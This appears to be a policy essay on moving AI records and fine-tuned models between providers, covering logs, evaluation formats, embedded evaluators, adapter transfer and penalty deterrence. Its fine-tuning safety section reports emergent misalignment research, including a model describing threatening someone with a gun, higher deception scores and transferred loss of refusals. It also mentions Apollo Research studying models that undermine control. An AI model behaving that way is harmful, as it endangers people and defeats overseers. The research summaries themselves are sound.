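Opus 4.5 scores far higher than Opus 4.1 with the Claude Code scaffold but lower with CORE-Agent. These percentages fit a test of 45 tasks, so Opus 4.1's two scores differ by four tasks, which could be chance, while Opus 4.5's differ by 16, which is very unlikely to be chance. A customer who changed the model and the scaffold at the same time couldn't tell which had caused a change in the score.

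Agents that work through many steps probably depend more on their scaffold than a model that reads one claim and returns one score. But scores on simpler tests can also vary with the testing software. Batzner and colleagues mention an older case in which LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same exam questions because the testers used different software.

They also reran 14 simple tests on three older open models and compared each answer's score with the published one. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, and the researchers attributed the rest to randomness in how models generate text. Other mismatches had less obvious causes. In one test, the published records for one model contained empty answers, all marked wrong, while the rerun produced real answers and slightly higher scores. In another, the rerun used the same method to choose test cases but got different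 ones because the data-processing software now put the rows in a different order.

The benefits office can learn from both. It should save the old model's answers, since a score of zero alone doesn't show whether the model was wrong or the connection failed. It should also save the test claims themselves, not just instructions for selecting them, such as "take 1,000 claims from the 2026 file with this random seed".

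### Formats for evaluation results

The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, an open-source tool for testing models. According to Batzner and colleagues, an Inspect log records the task, test data, model, software versions and settings, along with a trace and score for each test case. The log is a good record for someone who also uses Inspect, but other testing tools write their results differently. The researchers found 31 formats in all.

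The Every Eval Ever project offers a common format and programs that convert logs from Inspect and two other widely used tools. Each record shows who ran the test, on which model, through which service and with what settings. It also shows whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 is a good score for the rate of toxic answers but a poor one for working code. A companion file can hold every prompt, answer and score. The main record stores that file's hash and number of rows, so a recipient can tell whether anyone has changed or shortened it.

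If an AI model graded the answers, the Inspect converter can also keep that model's name and instructions. But conversion can introduce errors. When a test case has no numeric score, the converter for another tool, lm-eval-harness, enters a zero and marks the answer as incorrect. Suppose the office's old system got 950 of 1,000 test claims right and 30 wrong, and the scoring program failed on the other 20. Its accuracy on the scored claims is 950 out of 980, or 96.9%. Recalculating from the converted cases gives 95%, which makes the new system seem better by comparison.

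The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most existing results. Averaged across the 31 formats, 100% of records included the model's name, but only 23% included the temperature and 27% the service that ran the model. Most of these results come from public leaderboards and papers, whereas an office that runs its own tests already knows these details and only has to record them.

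A much simpler format is sometimes enough. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires only a problem number and a score on each line. An office that has the list linking problem numbers to claims could use such a file to find every claim on which the old and new systems differ. Without the list, it could only calculate averages.

An organization can use a shared format without publishing its results. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to put a score on a model's public page with a link to the full record, which suits public tests. The benefits office, whose test cases contain real people's claims, could use the same format privately because the program that checks a record runs on the user's own computer.

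### How many claims the comparison needs

Suppose the old system wrongly sends 2% of valid claims for closer inspection, and the office wants to know whether the new one does so 4% of the time. That would double the number of people who wait for no reason. With two separate random samples, the number of valid claims needed for each system is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

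The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the systems are equally good (in a two-sided test). The 0.84 gives the office an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The middle part measures how much the two error rates vary by chance, and the last part is the square of the difference the office wants to detect. In samples of this size, the office would expect about 23 errors from the old system and 46 from the new one.

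With 200 claims per system, the office would expect four errors from one system and eight from the other. Chance can easily produce a gap that large, so the office would detect the real difference only about one time in five. Detecting a smaller difference, such as between error rates of 2% and 3%, takes far more claims, about 3,820 per system.

The office can reduce the number by giving both systems the same claims, because then only the claims on which they differ matter. If the new system repeats all of the old one's errors and adds some of its own, about 400 claims are enough. If the two make unrelated errors, using the same claims doesn't reduce the number. The office can't know in advance which will happen, so 1,140 is a sensible number to plan for.

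The same calculation applies to each group that the office wants to check separately. If one claimant in ten is disabled, a random set of 1,140 claims includes about 114 from disabled claimants, far too few to show whether their error rate has doubled. As with the hospital's pathology reports, the office would have to deliberately select more of their claims.

A model could screen the test set of 1,140 claims, at 5,000 tokens each, for about $20. This assumes the mid-range prices that Batzner and colleagues use in their cost estimates, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The correct answers cost much more because a caseworker has to settle each claim. If each one takes ten minutes, the set takes 190 hours. The office also has to collect the old model's answers while it still runs, so it should build the test set well before it plans to switch providers.

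### What outside evaluators can publish

Some evidence about a model comes from outside evaluators, who test it at the provider's invitation. Their access grew quickly in the second half of 2026, but the provider still controls much of what they find.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had employee-like access to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

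This power greatly affected a report that METR published three weeks later on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the confidential details could help other companies develop AI faster.

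That concern is legitimate, and many people worried about AI risk would share it. But METR says much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers can't judge whether the evaluators chose the right interpretation. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended significantly on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, unlike a departing customer whose provider leaves fields out of a log without saying so.

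Redactions haven't always been this extensive. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its evaluators had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. For the exercise with four companies that spring, METR stated that no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise.

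OpenAI announced its own pilot in November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo negotiated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week on-site review of the company's internal alignment tests.

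OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears to be much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

A customer who changes provider can keep the published reports, but the underlying evidence probably stays with the company that gave the evaluators access. If that company later closed or ended the arrangement, the evaluators might be unable to recheck findings they had made on its computers. The reports also cover the provider's models in general, so they can't replace the office's own test of how its fine-tuned version treats disabled claimants.

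The reports are hard to compare across providers too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings. An office choosing between two providers might have a four-month study of one and a six-week review of the other, each covering different questions and with different parts removed.

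## Moving a fine-tuned model to another provider

The benefits office can use its logs and test claims to check a new model, but those records don't give it a model that decides claims as the old one did. How much of the old model the office could move to another provider depends on how the old provider fine-tuned it and on what a rule would require that provider to hand over.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

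A language model is largely a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers that represents the text (the activations) and multiplies it by a large table of weights, W. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in every table. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves W alone and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product makes up the adapter. The fine-tuned layer then uses

W′ = W + BA

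A 4,096 × 4,096 layer has about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, the adapter's matrix B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and its matrix A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as the layer. The rank limits how many independent patterns of change the adapter can make to the layer.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that adapters this small match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fall behind when the data exceeds what the adapter can hold. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods score equally, they change the weights in structurally very different ways.

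An adapter is useless without its base model because it holds only a correction to that model's weights. *GRAFT* (Dinh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an adapter also goes wrong with a different base, because the activations it multiplies come from the base. For example, in a toy layer with two activations, the old base represents a claim as (3, 1) and has weights W of (0.05, 0.05), which gives a score of 0.2. The adapter is (0.2, 0), so it adds 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The total of 0.8 sends the claim to a caseworker. A new base has the same W in this layer, but its earlier layers have changed, and it represents the same claim as (1, 3). W still gives 0.2, but the adapter now adds only 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The total is 0.4, and the claim goes to quick approval.

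An adapter trained on one model often won't even load on its successor. When Alibaba replaced its open model Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3.5-2B, the number of layers fell from 28 to 24, and most of the new model's layers were of a different type.

### Four things a rule could demand

A portability duty for fine-tuned models could take four forms. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| What the provider must supply | What the customer can then do | What the provider gives up |
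|---|---|---|
| Training data and recipe | Train a replacement elsewhere | Its training settings |
| The adapter | Run the same model wherever the same base is available | Some details of the base's structure, and a hold on the customer |
| The full weights | Run, test and retrain the model on its own computers | The base model itself |
| Continued hosting, or escrow | Keep using the old model after leaving, or after the provider fails | Computing capacity, and control over when the model retires |

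The recipe includes the exact base version, the format and order of the examples, the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the number of passes through the data. A new provider can't simply copy these settings. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Chen, Ni and colleagues tested two pairs of models in *Heirloom* (2026) and found that retraining worked best with eight passes on one new base and two on the other.

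Full weights give the customer the most freedom, but running them takes a lot of hardware. A model with 200 billion weights, one outside estimate for GPT-4o, takes 400 GB at two bytes per weight. The customer also needs the software that splits text into tokens and any filters the provider ran alongside the model.

Under continued hosting, the provider keeps the old model running for a fixed period at a price set in advance. In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds a copy and runs or releases it after an agreed event, such as the provider's insolvency. Both give the customer less freedom than owning the weights. They impose the strongest duty in the sense that the provider, or someone it pays, must keep working after the customer has left.

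Training data alone can't show what the old model would have decided if a claimant had listed another address. The other three can, but the adapter only works for this if somebody still runs exactly the same base model.

### Putting an old adapter on an updated base

The easiest move should be to a newer version of the same base model, and early results were encouraging. In *PortLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained adapters on the open model Mistral-7B, updated the model by training it further on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, and then applied the old adapters without retraining them. On yes-or-no reading questions, the old adapter scored 90.2%, compared with 90.7% for a new one trained on the updated model. On school maths problems, the old adapter scored 41.3% and the new one 35.0%.

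Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, got much worse results than Khan and colleagues' main experiment when they used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, although they also updated it on OpenOrca. Combining the update and the old adapter at full strength gave only 35.6% accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts by topic. Searching for better proportions of the two raised accuracy to 77.2%. One possible reason for the difference is that Khan and colleagues' update was itself an adapter, so it may have disturbed the model less. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) found that moving changes between versions works best when the versions are "linearly connected", which roughly means that blends of their weights also work well.

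Chen and colleagues used a real vendor update, which is a better test than a simulated one. They trained a separate adapter on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B for each of 19 people, to predict which of 15 tags that person would give a film. They then copied the adapters to Alibaba's refreshed version of the model, which had the same structure. The adapters loaded without trouble, but average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and 23% of the answers that had been right were now wrong.

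An adapter that loads and returns plausible scores could be more dangerous for the office than one that fails to load. If a host updates its base model but keeps customers' old adapters, thousands of decisions might change without any error message.

### Moving it to a different base

Researchers have tried two ways of moving fine-tuning between different models. One converts the weights, or their effect on the activations, by calculation. The other trains a new adapter to copy the old model's answers.

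*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights of both base models to convert an adapter from one to the other, without any training data. This took 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. In 14 of 16 tests with models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the converted adapter changed the new base's score by less than 1%. Adapters trained directly on the new base often gained little on these tests too. But where direct training did help, the conversion could miss nearly all of the benefit. On a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, direct training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score from 56.6% to 60.9%, while the converted adapter raised it only to 56.7%.

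*LoRA-X* (2025) reports that converted adapters did about as well as directly trained ones, but the tests used image generators and measured picture quality and similarity. The method also needs adapters designed for it from the start, so an office couldn't use it to convert an ordinary adapter.

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, measure how fine-tuning changed the old model's activations and calculate new weights that produce a similar change in the new model. This worked well for instruction following, where the larger model scored 43.5%, compared with 43.8% when fine-tuned directly. In maths, it added only about one point.

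The teacher method comes from *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), which was meant to help hosts that aren't allowed to keep their clients' data. The new base model generates practice questions from five examples. A filter the host has already trained on the original data discards unrealistic questions. The old fine-tuned model answers the rest, and the host trains a new adapter on those answers.

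| Study | Move | Test | New base alone | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B to Llama-3.2-3B | Hard science questions | 68.4% | 70.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B to Llama-2-13B | 27 reasoning tasks | 37.9% | 43.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B to Gemma-7B | 27 reasoning tasks | 37.8% | 44.1% or 45.4%, depending on the filter |
| Rinaldi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | Following instructions | 25.4% | 43.5% |
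| Rinaldi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B to Qwen2.5 3B | School maths | 73.9% | 75.1% |

An old adapter can also be a starting point for new training. Dinh and colleagues moved adapters from a Qwen language model to a closely related model that also handles images, then trained them further. Average accuracy on ten text tasks was 83.3%, compared with 82.2% for adapters that started from random numbers. The gain was small even though the two models share most of their design.

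Some conversions make the new model less accurate than it was without an adapter. Chen and colleagues built their own version of a published conversion method and used it to move the film adapters from Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini. Accuracy was 8.9% with the converted adapters, compared with 26.3% for Phi-4-mini without any adapter and about 7% for picking one of the 15 tags at random.

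The office couldn't run most of these methods on a closed model. Xia and colleagues' method needs the weights of both base models, and Rinaldi and colleagues' method needs activations from both the old and new models. The filter in the teacher method has to be in place before the original data is gone. A rule that relied on these methods would therefore have to require the old provider to take part in the move.

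### Retraining from the same examples

Retraining is less elegant but more dependable. Xu and colleagues estimate that a typical adapter takes about four hours on one data-centre chip. A host with 2,000 adapters would need about 8,000 hours, which is a burden, but the computing is cheap for one office.

Chen and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for oversight, because they counted how many right answers each method lost. They moved the 19 people's film adapters across three changes of base model. The table shows accuracy, then the share of previously right answers that became wrong.

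| Method | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old fine-tuned model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| Retrained on the person's own tags | 56.7%, lost 21% | 61.2%, lost 15% | 57.2%, lost 17% |
| Trained on the old model's answers for the same films | 56.2%, lost 14% | 59.5%, lost 15% | 56.7%, lost 13% |
| Trained on the old model's answers for invented films | 53.1%, lost 15% | 56.8%, lost 16% | 55.5%, lost 13% |

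Retraining kept or improved accuracy every time, but it changed many individual answers. In the first column, the old model would get about 543 of 1,000 films right. The retrained model would get roughly 114 of those wrong and 138 others right. Accuracy would rise by only 24 films per 1,000, even though about 250 films would switch between right and wrong.

The losses would be smaller if the office's models were much more accurate. But even if the old and new systems each decide 95% of its 40,000 claims a year correctly, up to 2,000 people a year could get a wrong decision from the new system when the old one would have been right.

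Training the new model on the old model's answers preserved more of the right answers in two of the three moves. It also preserved more of the old model's mistakes, which retraining on people's real choices tended to correct. If the old model had unfairly sent disabled claimants for closer inspection, a model trained on its answers would probably do the same. An office should therefore train on the old model's answers if it wants continuity, but retrain on people's real choices if it wants to fix a known fault.

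The teacher method also gives a reason to save more than the final decision. Chen and colleagues trained the new adapters on the probability that the old model gave each tag. When they used only its top choice, accuracy was 1.8 to 3.3 points lower. For the office, that means keeping the score of 0.71 as well as the note that the claim went to a caseworker. (The old provider's terms may restrict training on its outputs.)

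Retraining the same base model on the same examples doesn't produce the same model twice. When Chen and colleagues repeated some of their runs on the two Qwen upgrades without changes, accuracy for the same person differed by 2.4 and 3.0 points on average. Changing the base adds to these differences. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) describes training ten base models on each of ten datasets. Models from the same family responded alike, but two datasets that complemented each other in one model could conflict in another. If an office had trained its old model on caseworkers' decisions and appeal rulings together, the mixture might work less well on a new base. It is also hard to make up for a weaker base. In *OpenDataArena* (2025), the ranking of three base models stayed the same after fine-tuning on the same datasets.

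### What fine-tuning can do to safety

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves in others. Even harmless training data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by about 6.5% in one common type of model.

Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and another on secure code. The model trained on insecure code did worse on all six tests, including by 23 points on deception. They also trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, both ways and gave each version the start of a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed it. The version trained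 on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Schreiber and Goldstein then trained 12 open models on the same data. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one of the two. So the same data can misalign one base model but not another, and two training runs on the same base model can give different results.

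Other researchers consider the effect more general. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even with rank-1 adapters, which have just 8,192 numbers for the layer of 16.8 million weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports broad misalignment of 27.7% in a Qwen model with only 14 billion weights. Differences in training data may explain much of the disagreement, since Schreiber and Goldstein also cite work in which medical and security data had a stronger effect than insecure code.

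The base model seems to matter because fine-tuning strengthens something already in it. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, researchers found a pattern of activations that existed before fine-tuning. When they removed it throughout training, misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to the original model without fine-tuning, that model became misaligned too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could help predict alignment scores afterwards. A host could use such measurements to screen a base model, but a customer who sees only the model's answers can't.

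A simpler precaution is to stop training before misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned its task. The last safe copy had learned 93% of the task on average. They couldn't get such copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, but training it with a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill. A new provider that trains for longer to gain a point of accuracy on the office's claims could therefore make the model less safe.

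The office's risk is probably lower than in these experiments, because they mostly used deliberately harmful examples and its caseworkers' decisions aren't meant to harm anyone. But the old model's good behaviour doesn't show that a new base model trained on the same decisions will behave as well.

Direct transfer can also carry over unsafe behaviour. Rinaldi and colleagues took a small Qwen model that had lost most of its refusals through fine-tuning and transferred that change to a larger one. The larger model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 28% to 68%.

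### Testing the model again

The office should treat a retrained model, or an old adapter on a different base, as a new model and repeat all its tests. The tests should include questions unrelated to benefits, because the office's ordinary claims might never reveal emergent misalignment. If the office moves the exact weights to a new host, rerunning the saved test claims should be enough to catch differences in filters, settings or software.

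The office can't save much work by testing only the claims that seem most at risk. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in models' answers and found none that work everywhere. Losses also vary widely between updates. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared models that judge whether a document answers a search query. Correct judgements became wrong at a rate of 2.3% between two recent versions of Google's Gemini Flash and 28% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. With different instructions, the second figure fell to 11.5%, so the office should settle its instructions for the new model before testing it.

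It should also send each test claim more than once, because models can give different answers to the same input. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites measurements on open models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions whose results had reliably changed. For the same paper, researchers asked successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. Between the last two models, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking and by almost nothing under lenient marking. A person reading the answers might not have noticed the difference, but if the office's software expects "0.71" and the new model returns "Risk score: 0.71", the claim could get stuck.

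### Trade secrets, theft and copying

Providers can raise serious objections to releasing weights. Their strength depends on whether the base model is closed, meaning only its maker and licensed hosts have the weights, or open for anyone to download.

*Trade secrets.* A provider whose base model is closed has a good reason to refuse to hand over the full fine-tuned weights, because they contain the base model. A customer who also had the adapter could recover the base exactly by subtracting the adapter's changes from those weights (W = W′ − BA). The adapter alone reveals little more than the number and width of the layers it fits, and another licensed host might be able to run it. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI have both run GPT-4o. A rule could require one host to send the adapter directly to another that runs the same version, so that only companies that already have the base would hold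 it.

If the base model is open, the host would have a case for withholding parts of the training recipe but hardly any for withholding the adapter, because a customer can use the adapter without learning how the host made it.

Each extra copy of a closed model's weights is another target for theft, and nobody can recall stolen weights. A thief could also fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A benefits office is unlikely to guard the weights as well as a large AI company does, so the risk of theft is a strong objection to giving them to customers. It matters little for continued hosting, since no copy leaves the provider. Escrow adds one copy, which the escrow agent would have to protect as securely as the provider does.

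Nobody needs to steal an open base model, but the adapter can still be sensitive because it retains information about its training examples. Chen and colleagues point to attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in an adapter's training data. Someone who stole the office's adapter might learn that a certain person had claimed benefits. The office has to guard against this, but it already guards the claim files, so the risk doesn't justify a host's refusal to hand over the adapter.

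A competitor could sign up as a customer to get a closed model's weights, which is another argument against releasing them. It could also train its own model on the old model's answers, but any paying customer can already collect those. Continued hosting adds to this risk only if the customer can send unlimited requests. Chen and colleagues needed no more than 128 stored films per person to move a tagging adapter. The office's task is harder and might need thousands of claims, but a provider could still cap requests at a level that allows retraining and appeals but makes copying the whole model impractical.

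When the base model is open, rivals can download it themselves. Most of the adapter's value comes from the customer's examples, so the customer has a better claim to it than the host does. But if a host has privately improved an open model before fine-tuning it for customers, its adapters work properly only with the improved version. The host has good reason to protect that version, so the answers for closed models apply. A rule therefore couldn't rely on the base model's name to determine what a host must hand over.

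## Whether the health-records approach carries over to AI

The argument for a rule on AI records modelled on the information-blocking ban has five premises:

1. The company that holds the records gains by blocking them.
2. A rule can specify which records the company must hand over.
3. The records have a common format, or could soon have one.
4. The company can comply without undue harm to itself or anyone else.
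5. Somebody will enforce the duty.

If the first premise is false, there is little blocking to forbid. If any of the others is false, the rule would probably do little good. For patients' records, the first four hold fairly well, but the fifth is in doubt because the ban apparently led to no penalties in its first five years. For AI, how well the premises hold differs between logs, evaluation results and fine-tuned models.

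### What a provider gains by blocking

A customer stays with its provider if switching would cost more than the customer would gain. If a rival would save the benefits office $900,000 over three years but switching would cost $1 million, the office would stay. If a better export cut the cost of switching to $700,000, it would leave. The provider therefore has a reason to keep its exports poor, even if improving them would cost it almost nothing.

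Economists have studied this incentive since the 1980s. According to *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025), they found that firms can restrict interoperability to keep customers and make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Later studies of online platforms mostly link lower switching costs to stronger competition, though some researchers dispute that the link always holds.

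Fine-tuned models fit the theory best, because having to replace one is a large part of what makes it hard to leave a provider. In one fairly clear case, a provider cut off access to a fine-tuned model for competitive reasons. Windsurf, a coding tool, ran by default on an Anthropic model that Windsurf had fine-tuned. *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Anthropic executives said they wanted to avoid helping their chief competitor, and Anthropic also sells its own coding agent. However, Anthropic refused to supply a model rather than to export one, and a benefits office, unlike Windsurf, has no competitors.

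Withholding logs does less to keep a customer, because the office can screen new claims without its old logs. The provider benefits mainly because nobody can use the logs to find its mistakes, so it has the most reason to withhold logs that reveal a fault. It has the same reason to withhold evaluation results, particularly from tests that the model did badly on.

Record vendors also have a motive that AI providers mostly lack. *The Effects of Switching Electronic Health Record Developer on Specialty Referrals* examined out-of-network referrals by primary care doctors whose record vendor had changed. Referrals to specialists who used the new vendor rose 5.8%, and referrals to specialists who used the old vendor fell 4.2%. So each new customer can make a vendor slightly more attractive to nearby doctors. The benefits office has no similar reason to care which AI provider other offices use.

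Many AI records disappear without anyone blocking access to them. Providers delete logs after 30 days by default and retire models on a published timetable, often for reasons unrelated to keeping customers. A ban on interference might not prevent either, so an AI rule would need to require providers to keep records and export them.

### Specifying the records and the format

The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, has already tried to list what an AI customer should get. Its draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), gave the government ownership of everything agencies put into an AI system and everything the system produced for them, including logs and metadata.

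The draft also treated the government's own benchmarks, test data and testing methods as government data. It gave agencies a weaker claim to the provider's tests, letting them ask only for existing documents on matters such as testing methods, known biases and performance. For fine-tuned models, the government would own any customisation made specifically for it, and the contractor would keep the base model. This division works for an adapter, but a full set of fine-tuned weights would contain both parties' property.

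Even a detailed list can require a log that omits information an agency needs. A revised draft in June required audit logs that tracked how contractors processed data "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log might show that the model processed a claim at 9:05, but not what the claim file contained or what score the model returned. GSA had a good reason to leave the data out, which was to stop contractors' staff from reading it. But an agency that wanted to reconstruct its decisions would have to save that information itself.

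GSA's March draft required exports in open, machine-readable formats such as JSON or XML, with a description of their structure, but did not name a logging standard. Another system had to be able to rebuild the data, and the relationships within it, from the export. This goes further than the full export in US health care, where the vendor only has to publish a description of its format. Requiring a usable export without naming a standard also suits AI logs for now, because the shared formats are still changing and leave important fields optional. An agency could test compliance by loading the export into another system and trying to reconstruct some decisions.

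The format of records matters less if software can easily translate between formats. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* argues that AI agents can open up closed systems. An agent might well be able to convert any well-described log, but it couldn't restore an entry that the provider left out.

Evaluation results are easy to put in a common format, though the scores apply only to the model that was tested. A common format helps little with fine-tuned models, because an adapter needs a matching base model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) adds that proprietary interfaces, safety controls, hardware optimisation and licence terms can all limit a model's portability.

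### Objections about cost, privacy and small providers

GSA's drafts drew strong objections from companies that sell to the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement gave some of the fullest in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It called logging each interaction "operationally unworkable" for contractors whose staff use AI as a general aid, because every employee would have to log every use. That is a fair complaint about people who paste text into a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to the benefits office, whose software can log each claim automatically. GSA seems to have accepted part of the objection, since the final clause generally leaves out tools that contractors use only internally, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

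The coalition also pointed out that many contractors build on another company's model and can't make that company disclose anything. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers only the company that signed the contract. A better rule would cover whichever company holds the record. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed a similar principle to GSA: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The final clause passes the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data.

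Compliance could also cost small providers a larger share of their revenue. Suppose an export tool costs $400,000 a year to build and maintain. That is 0.01% of revenue for a provider that makes $4 billion a year, but 10% for a start-up that makes $4 million. The rule is meant to help customers leave large providers, but it could reduce the number of small providers they can move to. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, warned GSA about disproportionate burdens and asked for a phased timetable. Exempting small providers would lower the cost, but their customers may be the most likely to lose records in an insolvency. A longer deadline, or a free export tool that any provider could use, seems better.

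Privacy is a harder problem because every copy of a log is another place claimants' details could leak from. GSA's March draft required contractors to delete all government data and custom models when a contract ended, unless the government directed otherwise in writing. Deletion would protect the data from leaks, but an agency that forgot to direct otherwise could lose its only means of checking past decisions. The office could reduce the risk by keeping one protected copy of its logs and giving the new provider only the parts it needs.

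Evaluation results are the easiest of the three to hand over safely, at least when the test claims are invented or anonymised, and a fine-tuned model is the hardest. If the base model is closed, the risk of theft is a good reason not to release the full weights, so the fourth premise holds only for weaker duties, such as continuing to host the model.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) proposes assessing a disclosure mandate by comparing outcomes with and without it, accounting for how companies would adjust their fees and effort. A full evaluation would also count compliance costs and safety benefits. Nobody seems to have produced such an estimate for AI oversight records, so there are no reliable figures for the costs that providers call excessive or for the benefits to customers.

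### When a fine deters blocking

A provider that cares only about money will block if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains by blocking, p is the chance of a penalty and F is the size of the penalty. Suppose the provider would gain $5 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, as it is for health software vendors. If the regulator finds one violation, the fine can never deter the provider. Even if it were certain to pay, it would still be $4 million better off. If the regulator finds 20 violations, the fine could reach $20 million, and blocking stops paying only if the chance of a penalty exceeds 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. If the regulator usually imposes half the maximum, the chance has to exceed 50%.

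The way a regulator counts violations matters a great deal. HHS OIG counts adopting a blocking policy as one violation and each use of the policy as another. It explained that large companies could otherwise block information nationwide, knowing they would never pay more than $1 million. Under the same method, an AI provider that adopted a policy of withholding logs and used it against 19 departing customers would have committed 20 violations.

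Fining vendors per violation works less well when most of the gain comes from one customer. HHS OIG gives the example of a vendor that puts an illegal export fee in a contract and later charges it, which counts as two violations. The maximum fine is then $2 million, which would not deter a vendor that gained $5 million from keeping one large customer, even if the vendor were certain to be caught.

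To deter blocking, the fine has to exceed the blocker's gain divided by the probability of being penalised. If one blocker in ten is penalised, a provider that gains $5 million would have to be fined more than $50 million. The law could set the maximum fine as a multiple of the gain, though a regulator would struggle to work out how much a provider earned from a customer that might have stayed anyway. It may be easier to reduce the gain. If a regulator can order the release of records within two weeks, the provider can't use the delay to keep the customer for another year.

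The calculation leaves out lawyers' fees, damage to the provider's reputation and the loss of government contracts, all of which make blocking less attractive. It also assumes that the provider weighs the odds, but some exports are poor because nobody has worked on them.

Violations are easier to detect for some records than for others. The office can compare the number of claims it sent with the number in the exported log, and it can check its test results against its copy of the test claims. If the provider hands over an adapter, the office can run saved claims through it and compare the scores. A missing detail in a training recipe is much harder to notice, because a retrained model would give some different answers even if the recipe were complete.

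### How AI records differ from patients' records

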